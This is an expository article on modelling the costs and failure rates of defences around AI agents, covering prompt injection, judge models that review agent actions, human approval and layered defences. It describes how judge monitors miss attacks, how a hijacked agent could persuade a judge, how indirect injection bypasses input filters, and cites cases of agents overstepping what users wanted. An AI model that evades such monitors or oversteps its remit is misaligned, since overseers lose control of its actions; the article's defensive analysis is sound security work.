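# Probability models for security spending and design decisions in AI systems

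## How a probability model describes a guarded AI system

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, changing a database or running a command. Companies that deploy agents put defences around them, such as filters on what the agent reads, a second model that checks its actions, or a person who approves the risky ones. Each defence sometimes fails, and each costs money or gets in the way of legitimate work. A probability model of security combines the failures, expense and disruption in one calculation, so that a builder can compare sets of defences before an attack happens.

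The method is much older than AI agents. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), written for US federal computer centres, had a section on "annual loss expectancy", followed directly by the choice of remedies. The National Bureau of Standards (1979) later worked through an example, the computer facility of an imaginary government agency, and called yearly loss figures fundamental to choosing safeguards cost-effectively. AI agents change the inputs more than the method, because many of the defences are now language models too, and their mistakes are hard to predict.

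### The example system

Suppose a company has an agent that reads incoming email and documents and can send messages, edit records and run commands. The main security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an email with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. To guard against such attacks, the company has a judge model read each action the agent proposes and allow or block it.

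Systems like this are widely used. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the judge, and so do edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the judge, which receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a hijacked agent could use those to persuade the judge to approve its actions. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied seven.

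A model can estimate the money lost to attacks from how often they come, what share get through and how much each success costs. In FAIR, a widely known framework for cyber risk, these inputs are called threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The example system faces 200 attempts a year, has one judge that misses 10.5 percent of them, and loses $20,000 per success. The number of attempts and the cost are invented. The 10.5 percent is a miss rate that Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured for judge models on 560 labelled harmful actions.

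An attempt here has to mean a harmful action that reaches the judge, because Yang's judges evaluated proposed actions. A poisoned email that the agent ignores doesn't count. If 1,000 poisoned documents arrived in a year and the agent obeyed one in five, the judge would evaluate 200 attempts. Multiplying all 1,000 by 10.5 percent would overstate the successes fivefold.

### Misses and false alarms

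The miss rate is the share of attacks that a layer (one defence in the system) fails to stop. It depends on the attacks as well as the layer, so the same judge can have very different miss rates on different sets of attacks. Anthropic's judge missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the first set could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7 percent of synthetic overstepping and 0.7 percent of synthetic prompt injections in its main attack categories. In the example, the lowest of these four rates gives a yearly loss of $28,000 and the highest gives $680,000. The 10.5 percent figure lies between those two rates and is reasonable to calculate with, but it does not describe judge models in general.

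Human approval also has a miss rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the judge stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Some of the gap may be because the testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than on their own projects.

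The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests or actions that a layer blocks or flags. Lowering it usually raises the miss rate. Anthropic's judge works in two passes. According to the company's figures, the quick first pass blocks 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and misses 6.6 percent of the overstepping cases. Adding a slower second pass, which reviews only what the first flagged, reduces false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. A miss rate is therefore hard to compare without the matching false alarm rate. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends that deployers fix a false alarm budget first and set the judge's threshold to meet it. The judge in that evaluation blocked 6 percent of legitimate calls at its default setting and missed the only attack in the sample.

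Small false alarm rates add up because most of what an agent does is legitimate. The two judges in Yang's study that each missed 10.5 percent also flagged 16 and 18 of 379 harmless actions, between 4 and 5 percent. At the lower rate, 4.2 percent, a reviewer would stop about 30 of OpenAI's 720 actions, while the actual reviewer stopped seven. Some of Yang's harmless cases were deliberately hard to judge, so the judges would probably flag ordinary harmless actions less often.

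### Two layers and the rules for combining them

Suppose the company adds a second judge. An attack now succeeds only if both judges miss it. Write A for "the first judge misses" and B for "the second judge misses". The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a conditional probability, the second judge's miss rate among attacks that got past the first. The result, P(A and B), is the joint miss rate, which is the share of attacks that every layer in the stack misses. The stack is the full set of layers an attack must get past.

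Independence is the assumption that the first judge's failure on an attack does not change the chance that the second one fails on it. P(B given A) then equals P(B), and the general rule simplifies to the product rule, which multiplies the miss rates. Two judges that each miss 10.5 percent of attacks would have a joint miss rate of 0.105 × 0.105, or about 1.1 percent. For n layers, the joint miss rate is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, where mᵢ is the miss rate of layer i.

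The joint miss rate can differ from that product even if the two solo miss rates stay the same. If the second judge misses half of the attacks that fooled the first, the joint miss rate is 5.25 percent. If it misses all of them, the rate stays at 10.5 percent and the second judge adds no protection. Testing the second judge alone would give the same result in both of these cases and in the case where the product is correct. Only testing both judges on the same attacks can distinguish the three.

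Adding layers raises the false alarm rate, because a legitimate action goes ahead only if every layer allows it. If two layers are independent, their combined rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the separate false alarm rates. Yang's two judges would together flag nearly 9 percent of harmless actions by this formula. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same formula to an input filter and an output filter with invented error rates, and calculate that 4.9 percent of legitimate requests would be wrongly blocked. Overlap between two judges' errors raises the joint miss rate but lowers the combined false alarm rate, so judges that wrongly flag the same actions annoy users less than judges that flag different ones.

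### Expected loss and three decisions

Expected loss is the average yearly loss, and for the example with one judge it takes a single line:

200 attempts × 0.105 × $20,000 = $420,000 a year, from about 21 successes.

When attacks come in several kinds with different costs, the builder does the calculation for each kind and adds the results. The cost of a successful attack is often the hardest number to estimate. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, recommends that managers count regulatory fines, downtime and the loss of customers' trust as well as the replacement cost of whatever an attacker takes or breaks. The $20,000 in the example has to include all of these costs.

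Builders want to use such a model to make three decisions, one of which is the total budget. A perfect extra defence would save the company at most $420,000 a year here, so further protection against these attacks is worth no more than that. How much to spend within that limit depends on the marginal benefit, which is the expected loss that the next unit of spending avoids.

Another question is how to divide the budget among layers. If a second judge's misses were independent of the first's, adding it would cut the expected loss by about $376,000, to about $44,000. If it misses half of what the first one misses, the loss falls by only half, to $210,000. Suppose the second judge costs $250,000 a year to run, counting the work it wrongly interrupts. The company then has a net gain of about $126,000 a year in the first case and a net loss of $40,000 in the second. The decision depends on how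 often the second judge misses what the first has missed, which testing each judge separately doesn't measure.

The last is the choice between architectures. The company could take away the agent's ability to send messages to outside addresses. This would reduce the number of harmful actions an attacker can get the agent to propose, without changing the judge's miss rate. The Frontier Model Forum calls controls of this kind deterministic, because they hold regardless of what the agent has read, and calls classifiers and other detectors probabilistic. A deterministic control makes the agent less useful. In this case, the agent could no longer answer customers. The $420,000 does not include that loss, so a builder comparing the two designs has to estimate it separately.

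### Average losses and rare large ones

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because this average equates a likely small loss with an unlikely enormous one. They defined risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, and drew the set as a curve. They sorted the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities starting from the worst, so each point on the curve gives the chance of a loss at least that large. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook, traces this type of curve to the nuclear industry of the 1960s, where it gave the chance of exceeding each number of deaths.

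With money in place of deaths, the result is a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that the yearly loss exceeds each amount. The curve usually comes from simulation. A program draws a random number of attempts for a year, decides at random which ones succeed, draws a cost for each success and adds up the costs. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how many simulated years exceeded each amount. Kovrr's *Quantified Cyber Risk Through an ERM Lens*, a vendor's commentary, points to a loss exceedance curve in US federal guidance, NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025).

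The table gives points on the curve for three invented versions of the example, each with an expected loss of $420,000. With steady losses, each of the 200 attempts independently has a 10.5 percent chance of succeeding, and every success costs $20,000. With a rare catastrophe, every success costs $10,000, and one in a thousand costs an additional $10 million. With a shared weakness, attackers in 10.5 percent of years find a trick that beats the judge every time, and in the other years every attempt fails.

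| Chance that the yearly loss exceeds | Steady losses | Rare catastrophe | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 10.5% |
| $300,000 | 90% | 4% | 10.5% |
| $500,000 | 15% | 2% | 10.5% |
| $1 million | under one in a million | 2% | 10.5% |
| $10 million | none | 2% | none |

A company with steady losses can treat them as a running cost, since they fall between about $260,000 and $580,000 in 19 years out of 20. The company exposed to the rare catastrophe loses less in nearly every year, around $210,000, but about once in 48 years it loses more than $10 million. If it holds only $2 million in reserve, it fails that year. The company with the shared weakness loses $4 million about once a decade. Its average loss is the same as the others' because averages add up whether or not the attempts are independent of each other. The loss curve does depend on independence,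 so a builder who knows only the expected loss cannot tell the three companies apart.

Kaplan and Garrick also argued that one curve is not enough. A builder who is unsure whether attackers will make 50 attempts or 800 should draw a curve for each possibility and state how likely each one is.

### Where the approaches part

Nearly everyone who models security accepts the arithmetic so far. They disagree about what goes into it.

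With a second judge, the company's expected loss is $44,000 if the layers fail independently, but much nearer $420,000 if they don't. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler FAIR-style models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated, and so omit the conditional terms.

The example treats the 200 attempts and the 10.5 percent as fixed, which assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who learns which actions get through will send more of those, and may make more attempts overall once some succeed. Models that allow for this are closer to game theory than to insurance tables.

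The numbers in these models are of two kinds, which Kaplan and Garrick called "frequency", measured by repeated trials, and "probability", a degree of belief. The 10.5 percent is a frequency, while a forecast of next year's attempts on a system that has never run is a degree of belief. A builder who has to decide now can't wait for more data, so some modellers use structured estimates from experts. Others prefer to restrict what the agent can do, so that less depends on the estimate.

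If a model's costs leave out interrupted work and lost features, the cheapest design appears to be an agent that does almost nothing. These losses are hard to price, but they can determine which architecture to choose.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, list validation among the open problems of AI risk modelling. Validation means comparing a model's predictions with outcomes that weren't used to build it, and it can be slow. In the example, a company with steady losses would learn within a year or two whether the estimate of 21 successes was about right. But a company facing the rare catastrophe has an 81 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, so a decade without a catastrophe would be very little evidence about whether the danger was real.

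## The case for spending until the next dollar saves less than a dollar

The running example's expected loss of $420,000 a year is an upper limit on the security budget, but it is too high to plan with. In 2002, accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model that gives a lower limit. They assumed that each dollar of security spending prevents less loss than the dollar before it, so a company should keep spending until the next dollar would save less than a dollar. For two ways of describing how spending reduces breaches, they found that this amount of spending is at most about 37 percent of the expected loss, or about $155,000 here.

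Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou applied the model to AI-driven attacks in *Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective* (2026). According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), they want companies to budget by risk instead of by compliance, and they keep 37 percent of expected loss as the general upper limit. The model needs no new term for AI because a company can update the existing inputs and repeat the calculation. Expected loss goes up if AI lets attackers make more attempts or do more damage, and the effect of each dollar of spending changes if AI makes defences better or worse.

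### The breach probability function

The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds against the defences the company already has. L is the loss if the attacks succeed, and z is the extra money the company spends on security. In the running example, v is the judge's miss rate of 0.105 and L is the $4 million the company would lose if all 200 attempts succeeded, so the expected loss vL is $420,000. Gordon and Loeb analysed a single breach. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, notes that the same analysis covers many breaches in a period if the company ignores any effect of one breach on the next.

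The breach probability function S(z, v) gives the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z. For the agent, this is the joint miss rate of whatever stack the money buys. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate the conditions that Gordon and Loeb placed on it:

- S(z, 0) = 0. A system that no attack can breach stays that way.
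- S(0, v) = v. Without new spending, the vulnerability doesn't change.
- S falls as z rises, and each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. In mathematical terms, S is decreasing and convex in z.

Gordon and Loeb also assumed that a company can spend enough to bring S as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero. In *Extending the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2010) argued that they should also have required S to rise with v. Without that condition, the model allows a more vulnerable system to end up safer than a less vulnerable one after the same spending.

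Gordon and Loeb worked with two forms of S:

Power curve: S(z, v) = v / (az + 1)ᵇ

Exponential curve: S(z, v) = v^(az + 1)

The constants a and b describe how productive the spending is. On the power curve with b = 1, spending 1/a dollars halves the miss rate, and spending twice as much cuts it to a third of its original value. On the exponential curve, spending 1/a dollars squares the miss rate. If a is 0.00001 per dollar, spending $100,000 lowers the miss rate from 10.5 percent to 1.1 percent, the same result the product rule gives for adding a second, independent judge. The exponential curve therefore describes a company that can keep buying equally good layers that fail independently, while the power curve is less optimistic.

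### From the curve to a budget

The company wants to minimise the sum of its remaining expected loss and its spending:

total cost = L × S(z, v) + z.

At the lowest point, a small change in z leaves the total unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

−L × ∂S/∂z = 1.

The left side is the marginal benefit of one more dollar, and the right side is the dollar.

For the running example, take the power curve with b = 1 and an invented a of 0.00001 per dollar. The total cost is 420,000/(az + 1) + z, and the condition becomes

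420,000a / (az + 1)² = 1, so az + 1 = √4.2 ≈ 2.05 and z ≈ $105,000.

The first dollar spent saves $4.20, and each further dollar saves less, until the saving falls to $1 at $105,000 of spending. The expected loss is then $205,000. Spending and expected loss total $310,000 a year, which is $110,000 less than if the company spent nothing.

| Value of a, per dollar | Spending that halves the miss rate | Optimal spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
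|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | $200,000 | $90,000 | $290,000 | $380,000 |
| 0.00001 | $100,000 | $105,000 | $205,000 | $310,000 |
| 0.00002 | $50,000 | $95,000 | $145,000 | $240,000 |

Halving a lowers the budget because, with weaker defences, extra dollars stop paying for themselves sooner. Doubling it also lowers the budget, because stronger defences soon leave little loss to prevent. On this curve, the optimal budget can't exceed a quarter of the expected loss for any a, and a value of 0.00001 happens to put the company almost exactly at that limit.

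The table also supports using the model with rough inputs. Suppose the company spends $105,000 because it believes that a is 0.00001, but the true value of a is half or double that. Its total cost is then less than $1,000 a year above the minimum, because the total changes little near its lowest point. Errors in the miss rate matter more. At 0.7 percent, the lowest measured rate for judge models in the previous section, the first dollar saves only 28 cents, so the company should spend nothing. At 17 percent, it should spend about $161,000. If AI tools doubled the attempts to 400 a year, optimal spending would rise less than proportionally, from $105,000 to $190,000.

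If the curve is exponential and a is the same, the company should still spend about $100,000, but its remaining expected loss is $44,000 instead of $205,000. A company that assumes the wrong curve can therefore set about the right budget and still badly misjudge its remaining risk.

### Where the 37 percent ceiling comes from

The ceiling is useful because a company can calculate it from the expected loss without knowing a or b. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a short proof of it for any breach function that is log-convex, meaning that its logarithm is convex in spending. Each dollar then removes no larger a share of the remaining loss than the dollar before. This condition is stronger than convexity, which only requires the amount removed to shrink.

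Write E for the expected loss before any new spending, z* for the optimal spending and R for the loss that remains at that point. The last dollar spent saves one dollar, so it removes a share 1/R of the remaining loss. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share. Going back through all z* dollars, the loss must then grow by a factor of at least e^(z*/R), which gives

E ≥ R × e^(z*/R), and therefore z*/E ≤ (z*/R) × e^(−z*/R).

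The right side has the form x × e^(−x). Its maximum is 1/e, or about 0.368, at x = 1. Optimal spending therefore can't exceed E/e, which is about $155,000 for an expected loss of $420,000.

On the exponential curve, each dollar removes the same share of the remaining expected loss, so optimal spending can reach the ceiling. A company at the ceiling spends 37 percent of its original expected loss, still expects to lose another 37 percent, and saves the other 26 percent. On the power curve, optimal spending is always below the ceiling. It is at most 25 percent of the original expected loss when b = 1 and 30 percent when b = 2, and this maximum approaches 37 percent only as b becomes very large.

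Lelarge also explained why a real set of defences might be log-convex. He considered a list of protections, each with a price and a factor by which it reduces the chance of a loss, and assumed they work independently, so the factors multiply. For each budget, the company picks the combination with the lowest product. It buys the most cost-effective protections first, so each later dollar removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. If the protections overlap, the company has a higher miss rate at every budget, but the ceiling may still hold because overlap usually makes later protections even less effective.

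Lelarge's construction depends on the simplifying assumption that the company can buy a fraction of a protection. This matters for the second judge in the previous section. If its misses were independent of the first judge's, a company that had to buy all of it or none should have bought it, even though the price was 60 percent of the expected loss.

### Curves that break the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 1/e holds for every function that meets their conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it doesn't. His curve is

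S(z, v) = v(1 − z/m)ᵏ for z below m, and zero from there on,

where m is the price of removing the threat completely. As k comes down towards 2, optimal spending can approach half of the expected loss. For the running example with m = $420,000 and k = 2, the company should spend $210,000, well over the supposed maximum of $155,000.

Willemson then reshaped the end of the curve so that it never reaches zero, which made it meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions while keeping the same optimum. When he also dropped the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, k could approach 1 and optimal spending could approach 100 percent of the expected loss. A curve with k near 1 is almost a straight line, so each dollar removes nearly the same amount of loss. That amount is a growing share of the remaining loss, and log-convexity rules out a growing share.

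Some real threats fit Willemson's curve better than the standard curves because enough spending eliminates them entirely. Willemson's example was paying a hit man to kill a lone attacker. A less extreme example is removing an AI agent's ability to send external email.

Willemson describes how Kjell Hausken had already exceeded the ceiling using a logistic curve, on which early spending does little, further spending does a lot, and returns then diminish. A monitoring system that catches nothing until the company has paid for logging, software and trained staff could behave this way. Hausken's curve isn't convex, so it is further from the original model than Willemson's.

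Later accounts disagree about how widely the rule holds. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov with proving it in full generality. *SECAdvisor* (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023) responds to the 50 percent counterexample by correctly noting that both of Gordon and Loeb's standard forms are log-convex, but this defends the rule only for log-convex curves. Willemson's function meets the original conditions, so the ceiling can't be proved from those conditions alone. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou acknowledge in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the rule doesn't always hold when Lelarge's assumptions fail. A builder can treat 37 percent as a good first check on a budget of many small, divisible purchases, but not as a reason to reject a single expensive control that removes most of the risk.

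### Attacks in bursts and better technology

The original model covers one period with a fixed attack rate. Callegaro and colleagues instead use a Hawkes process, in which each attack makes another more likely for a while. In their simulations, the rate starts at 27 attacks a year. Each attack raises it by 9 a year, and half of that increase fades in about 17 days. The simulations produce around 60 attacks a year and an expected loss of about $390,000, close to the running example. The company can adjust its spending continuously, and its defences lose value at 20 percent a year.

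The recommended policy is adaptive and spends more during a burst of attacks. Its net benefit was 15 percent higher than that of the best constant spending rate when the company started with little added protection, and 2.6 percent higher when it started with a lot. Very little of this gain came from reacting to bursts. The adaptive policy beat a schedule fixed in advance by only 0.04 to 0.6 percent when the schedule came from a model with the right average number of attacks and no clustering. The gap grew to 7.6 to 11.4 percent when the fixed schedule wrongly assumed an average of 27 attacks a year, so estimating the average correctly mattered far more than modelling the bursts.

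Optimal spending in the simulations was also higher when attacks were more clustered, but the more clustered case also had more attacks, about 61 a year compared with about 33 by the paper's formula. The calculation also counts only average losses, as Callegaro and colleagues acknowledge. A company that could go bankrupt after one bad month has more reason to prepare for bursts of attacks than these results suggest.

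*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) considers what happens when a much better defence arrives, such as software that looks for unusual behaviour in large amounts of network data. It divides time into periods and changes the power curve to v/(az + 1)^(b + d), where d rises from 0 to 1 once the company adopts the new technology. The paper argues that optimal spending would fall, because the company could get the same protection for less money.

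Better technology doesn't always justify a smaller budget. In the running example, moving from d = 0 to d = 1 cuts the remaining loss from $205,000 to $102,000 but lowers optimal spending only from $105,000 to $103,000. If a is half as large, optimal spending rises from $90,000 to $123,000, because purchases that weren't worth making before now are. Percia David and colleagues did not simulate or test their extension. The extension's practical advice is still sound. A company that gets a much better judge model should redo the calculation instead of adjusting last year's budget.

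### Objections and replies

With a budget of $105,000, the company still has to decide whether to buy another judge, an input filter or more hours of human review. Each point on Lelarge's curve corresponds to a particular set of protections, so the company could read its answer from the curve. But to draw the curve, it first needs to know what each layer costs and how well it works alongside the others, and by then it has solved most of the problem of which layer to buy.

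Gordon, Loeb and Zhou divide a company's security budget among the groups of data it protects. In their example, a hypothetical appliance maker sorts its data into 20 groups, worth $20 million to $100 million each, with breach probabilities from 20 to 80 percent. It adds $1 million at a time to the spending on each group, as long as each addition saves at least $1 million. The most vulnerable groups don't always get the most money. Of the groups worth $100 million, the one with a 20 percent chance of a breach gets $4 million, while the one with an 80 percent chance gets $3 million, because the first few million dollars spent on it remove nearly all of the risk.

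An agent's builder could do the same with tools, drawing separate curves for sending email, editing records and running commands. This would direct money to the riskiest tools, but the builder would still have to choose a layer. Franco and colleagues' planning software, SECAdvisor, calculates an optimal amount to spend on each segment of a company's data, then gets its product recommendations from a separate program. Gordon (2025), in *Risk Matters*, likewise calls the share of the budget that should go to AI defences a "subsidiary question" and says the answer depends on each organisation's costs.

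The breach function is a bigger problem, because nobody observes it directly. A company sees what happened at the amount it spent, but not what would have happened at other amounts. In 2006 Willemson saw no reason to assume that either standard form matched any real case. By 2010 he could point to one study, in which Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura found that data on email viruses fitted the exponential curve better than the power curve. He called this evidence "rather remote", since Tanaka and Matsuura had compared only those two families and other curves might have fitted better. More recent work hasn't solved this problem. Callegaro and colleagues took values for a and b in line with an earlier calibration on synthetic data, and Percia David and colleagues did not measure theirs.

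The model requires estimates of the chance of a breach, the size of the loss and the productivity of spending, and the 2026 paper lists making these estimates as three of its eight budgeting problems. *Investing in Cybersecurity* argues that systematic estimates are still better than completely ad hoc ones, and that the model should support business judgment without replacing it. The flat bottom of the cost curve strengthens that argument, at least for errors in a.

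Unlike most buyers of security products in 2002, AI builders can also measure points on the curve before they commit to a budget. They can run a judge model on labelled attacks at several levels of spending, for instance with one review pass and then with two. Those measurements describe the attacks in the test set, however, and real attackers can change their methods. Gordon himself writes that AI has made the contest between attackers and defenders more adaptive. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who responds, and in that model a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss.

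The calculation also leaves out losses to other people unless the company adds them. Suppose each successful attack on the agent exposes customers' messages and costs those customers $30,000, in addition to the company's own $20,000 loss. With 21 successes a year, customers lose $630,000 and the total expected loss is $1.05 million. The ceiling rises from $155,000 to $386,000, and optimal spending on the power curve rises from $105,000 to $224,000. Gordon and Loeb added outsiders' losses to their model in this way in 2015 and applied the same 37 percent limit to the combined loss.

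Including these losses in a formula doesn't make a company pay for them. A company that counts only its own losses will stop spending at $105,000, and its customers will go on losing about $307,000 a year. Lelarge found a similar problem in networks, where each member's security protects the others, so all of them invest too little. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou conclude that private firms need additional incentives to spend the socially optimal amount.

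## The case for many imperfect layers

Gordon and Loeb's model treats security as one pool of money and leaves out the layers of defence that the money buys. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models those layers. His *Defense in Depth* (2019), named after the security industry's term for stacking imperfect defences, gives the basic formulas. His *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026, with a nearly identical version posted in 2025) applies them to AI-driven attacks. His main conclusion is that a few extra layers can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

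### Stopping every attempt

What Lohn calls a blockade strategy requires the stack to stop every attempt. Suppose the stack has n layers, each with miss rate p, and attackers make N attempts.

1. If the layers fail independently, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of pⁿ.
2. If the attempts are also independent of each other, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.
3. The chance of at least one breach, L, is therefore

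L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

When L is small, it is close to N × pⁿ. Rearranging gives the number of attempts that a stack can face at a chosen level of risk:

N ≈ L / pⁿ.

Each extra layer multiplies this number by 1/p. Lohn's example has ten weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time. Together they miss about one attempt in 4,600, so five attempts have a 0.1 percent chance of producing a breach. Keeping that chance at 0.1 percent against five million attempts takes 27 layers. The defender could also keep ten layers and lower each one's miss rate to 10.7 percent, about the rate Yang measured for single judge models.

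In the running example, a company facing 200 attempts a year would need six independent judges, each missing 10.5 percent of attempts, to bring the chance of any breach below 0.1 percent. If AI raised the number of attempts a millionfold, to 200 million, the company would need twelve.

Assuming that every layer has the same miss rate is a cautious simplification. For a given average miss rate, the product of the rates is largest when they are all equal, so a real stack with uneven layers does better than the formula predicts.

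Assuming that layers fail independently is optimistic. Lohn's 2019 paper relaxes this assumption with a dependence factor f, so that each added layer misses a share f × p of the attacks that got past the earlier ones. If that share is one half instead of 10.5 percent, f is about 4.8, and the company needs 16 judges instead of six for its 200 attempts. Even this may be too optimistic, because if a common-cause failure could defeat every layer at once, adding layers could not bring the joint miss rate below the probability of that failure.

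Independence between attempts helps the attacker. A worm that tries the same trick a million times will usually either fail every time or succeed every time, so the extra attempts add little risk. Lohn worries that AI attackers could be creative enough to make each attempt different.

In 2019 he added a similar factor, g, for attackers who resemble each other, and concluded that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among layers hurts. He is right that one helps and the other hurts, but his comparison of their sizes isn't reliable. The formula takes the chance that all attackers fail and multiplies it by g once for each attacker after the first. In the example with ten layers and five attackers, any g above about 1.0003 makes that chance greater than 1.

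### Layers that can't see the attack

A single p also doesn't show that some layers are useless against some attacks. Darapaneni and colleagues show this with an AI assistant that answers an insurance officer's questions from company documents. They give each defence an invented chance of stopping each kind of attack, assume independence, and add the defences one at a time. The defences fall into four groups: the model's training and instructions, filters on input and output, access rules for documents, and an architecture that isolates untrusted text. In that architecture, a model with no permissions reads outside documents and passes only a structured summary to the model that can act.

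The table gives the share of attacks that still succeed. Direct injection comes from the user, indirect injection comes from a document, and unauthorised retrieval means fetching a file that the user has no right to see.

| Defences in place | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Unauthorised retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Plus input filter | 12% | 76% | 100% |
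| Plus output filter | 6% | 42% | 100% |
| Plus document access rules | 6% | 42% | 2% |
| Plus isolated reader | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |

The input filter stops many direct injections but almost no indirect ones, because the retrieved document doesn't pass through it. Only one defence has any effect on unauthorised retrieval. A builder who counted five layers and applied pⁿ would overestimate the stack's protection against every attack in the table.

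Averaging over kinds of attack doesn't fix this. Suppose half of the attempts are direct injections and half are indirect, and the company uses the model and both filters. Multiplying the three layers' average miss rates gives 20 percent, but the true joint miss rate is 24 percent, because indirect injections are hard for all three layers to catch. An attacker who notices this will send only indirect injections and succeed 42 percent of the time.

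Darapaneni and colleagues also simulated 2,000 requests per class, and the results were within 1.5 percentage points of the formula's. This only checks their arithmetic, since the simulation used the same invented probabilities. The calculation is most useful for finding attacks that only one layer can stop, which a builder can do before measuring anything precisely.

### Time to notice the attacker

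Lohn's other strategy, delay, doesn't need any layer to hold. Each layer takes the attacker some time τ to beat, and the defender may notice and remove the attacker during that time. If the defender notices at a constant rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ and the chance of beating one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ). Suppose also that attackers cover their tracks, so that the defender can catch them only at the layer they are working on. The chance of beating n layers unnoticed is then e^(−λτn), which replaces pⁿ in the blockade formula:

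L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))ᴺ.

The product λτ is the time an attacker needs to beat a layer divided by the average time defenders need to notice the attack. If it equals 1, each layer exposes 63 percent of the attackers who reach it, and 21 layers keep the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds at 0.1 percent.

For an AI agent, the product of the detection rate and the time an action takes may be tiny. If the company's monitoring takes four hours on average to notice a hijacked agent, an action that takes ten seconds has a 0.07 percent chance of exposing it. If that action is sending an email, holding outgoing email for an hour would raise the chance to 22 percent. Lohn points out that defenders can deliberately add delays by requiring human approval, limiting transfer speeds or locking accounts.

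If AI makes both sides s times faster, the time to beat a layer falls to τ/s and the rate of noticing rises to sλ. Their product is still λτ, so each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. The speedup matters only because attackers who get caught can try again sooner, which multiplies the number of attempts by s.

Lohn considers 1,000 attackers over a period 100,000 times as long as it takes to beat one layer. An attacker lasts, on average, just long enough to beat one layer before being removed (λτ = 1), so the group makes about 100 million attempts, and the defender needs 26 layers to keep the chance of a breach to 0.1 percent. (Lohn's formula for the number of attempts seems to have one term inverted, and correcting it adds one layer here.) If both sides become a million times faster, the defender needs 40 layers. If only the attackers become faster, by a factor of two, the defender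 needs 51.

A defender should therefore worry much more about falling behind in speed than about everything getting faster. It is hard to predict which will happen. As Lohn notes, many steps on both sides are already automated, phishers have to wait for people to respond, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

### Attackers who learn

Attackers in the two models so far cannot learn from failure. According to CSET's summary of his op-ed *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn warned that defence in depth could break down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. His 2026 paper models such attackers and reaches a more hopeful conclusion.

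In this model, an attacker works through the layers one at a time. Each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability p, and a beaten layer stays broken for that attacker. The attacker fails (1 − p)/p times per layer on average, so an attacker who is never caught eventually gets through any finite number of layers. The layers protect the company because each failed attempt has a chance d of exposing the attacker. When that happens, the company removes the attacker and repairs all the layers.

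To find the chance that an attacker gets through undetected, Lohn uses the average number of failures as an exponent:

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p).

His example has 15 layers, an average of 20 attempts to beat each one, and a 5 percent chance of detection per attempt. Nineteen of the 20 attempts at each layer fail, so the average attacker fails 285 times. The chance of avoiding detection 285 times is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the formula gives a 4.4 percent chance of at least one breach, which matches the published figure of less than 5 percent.

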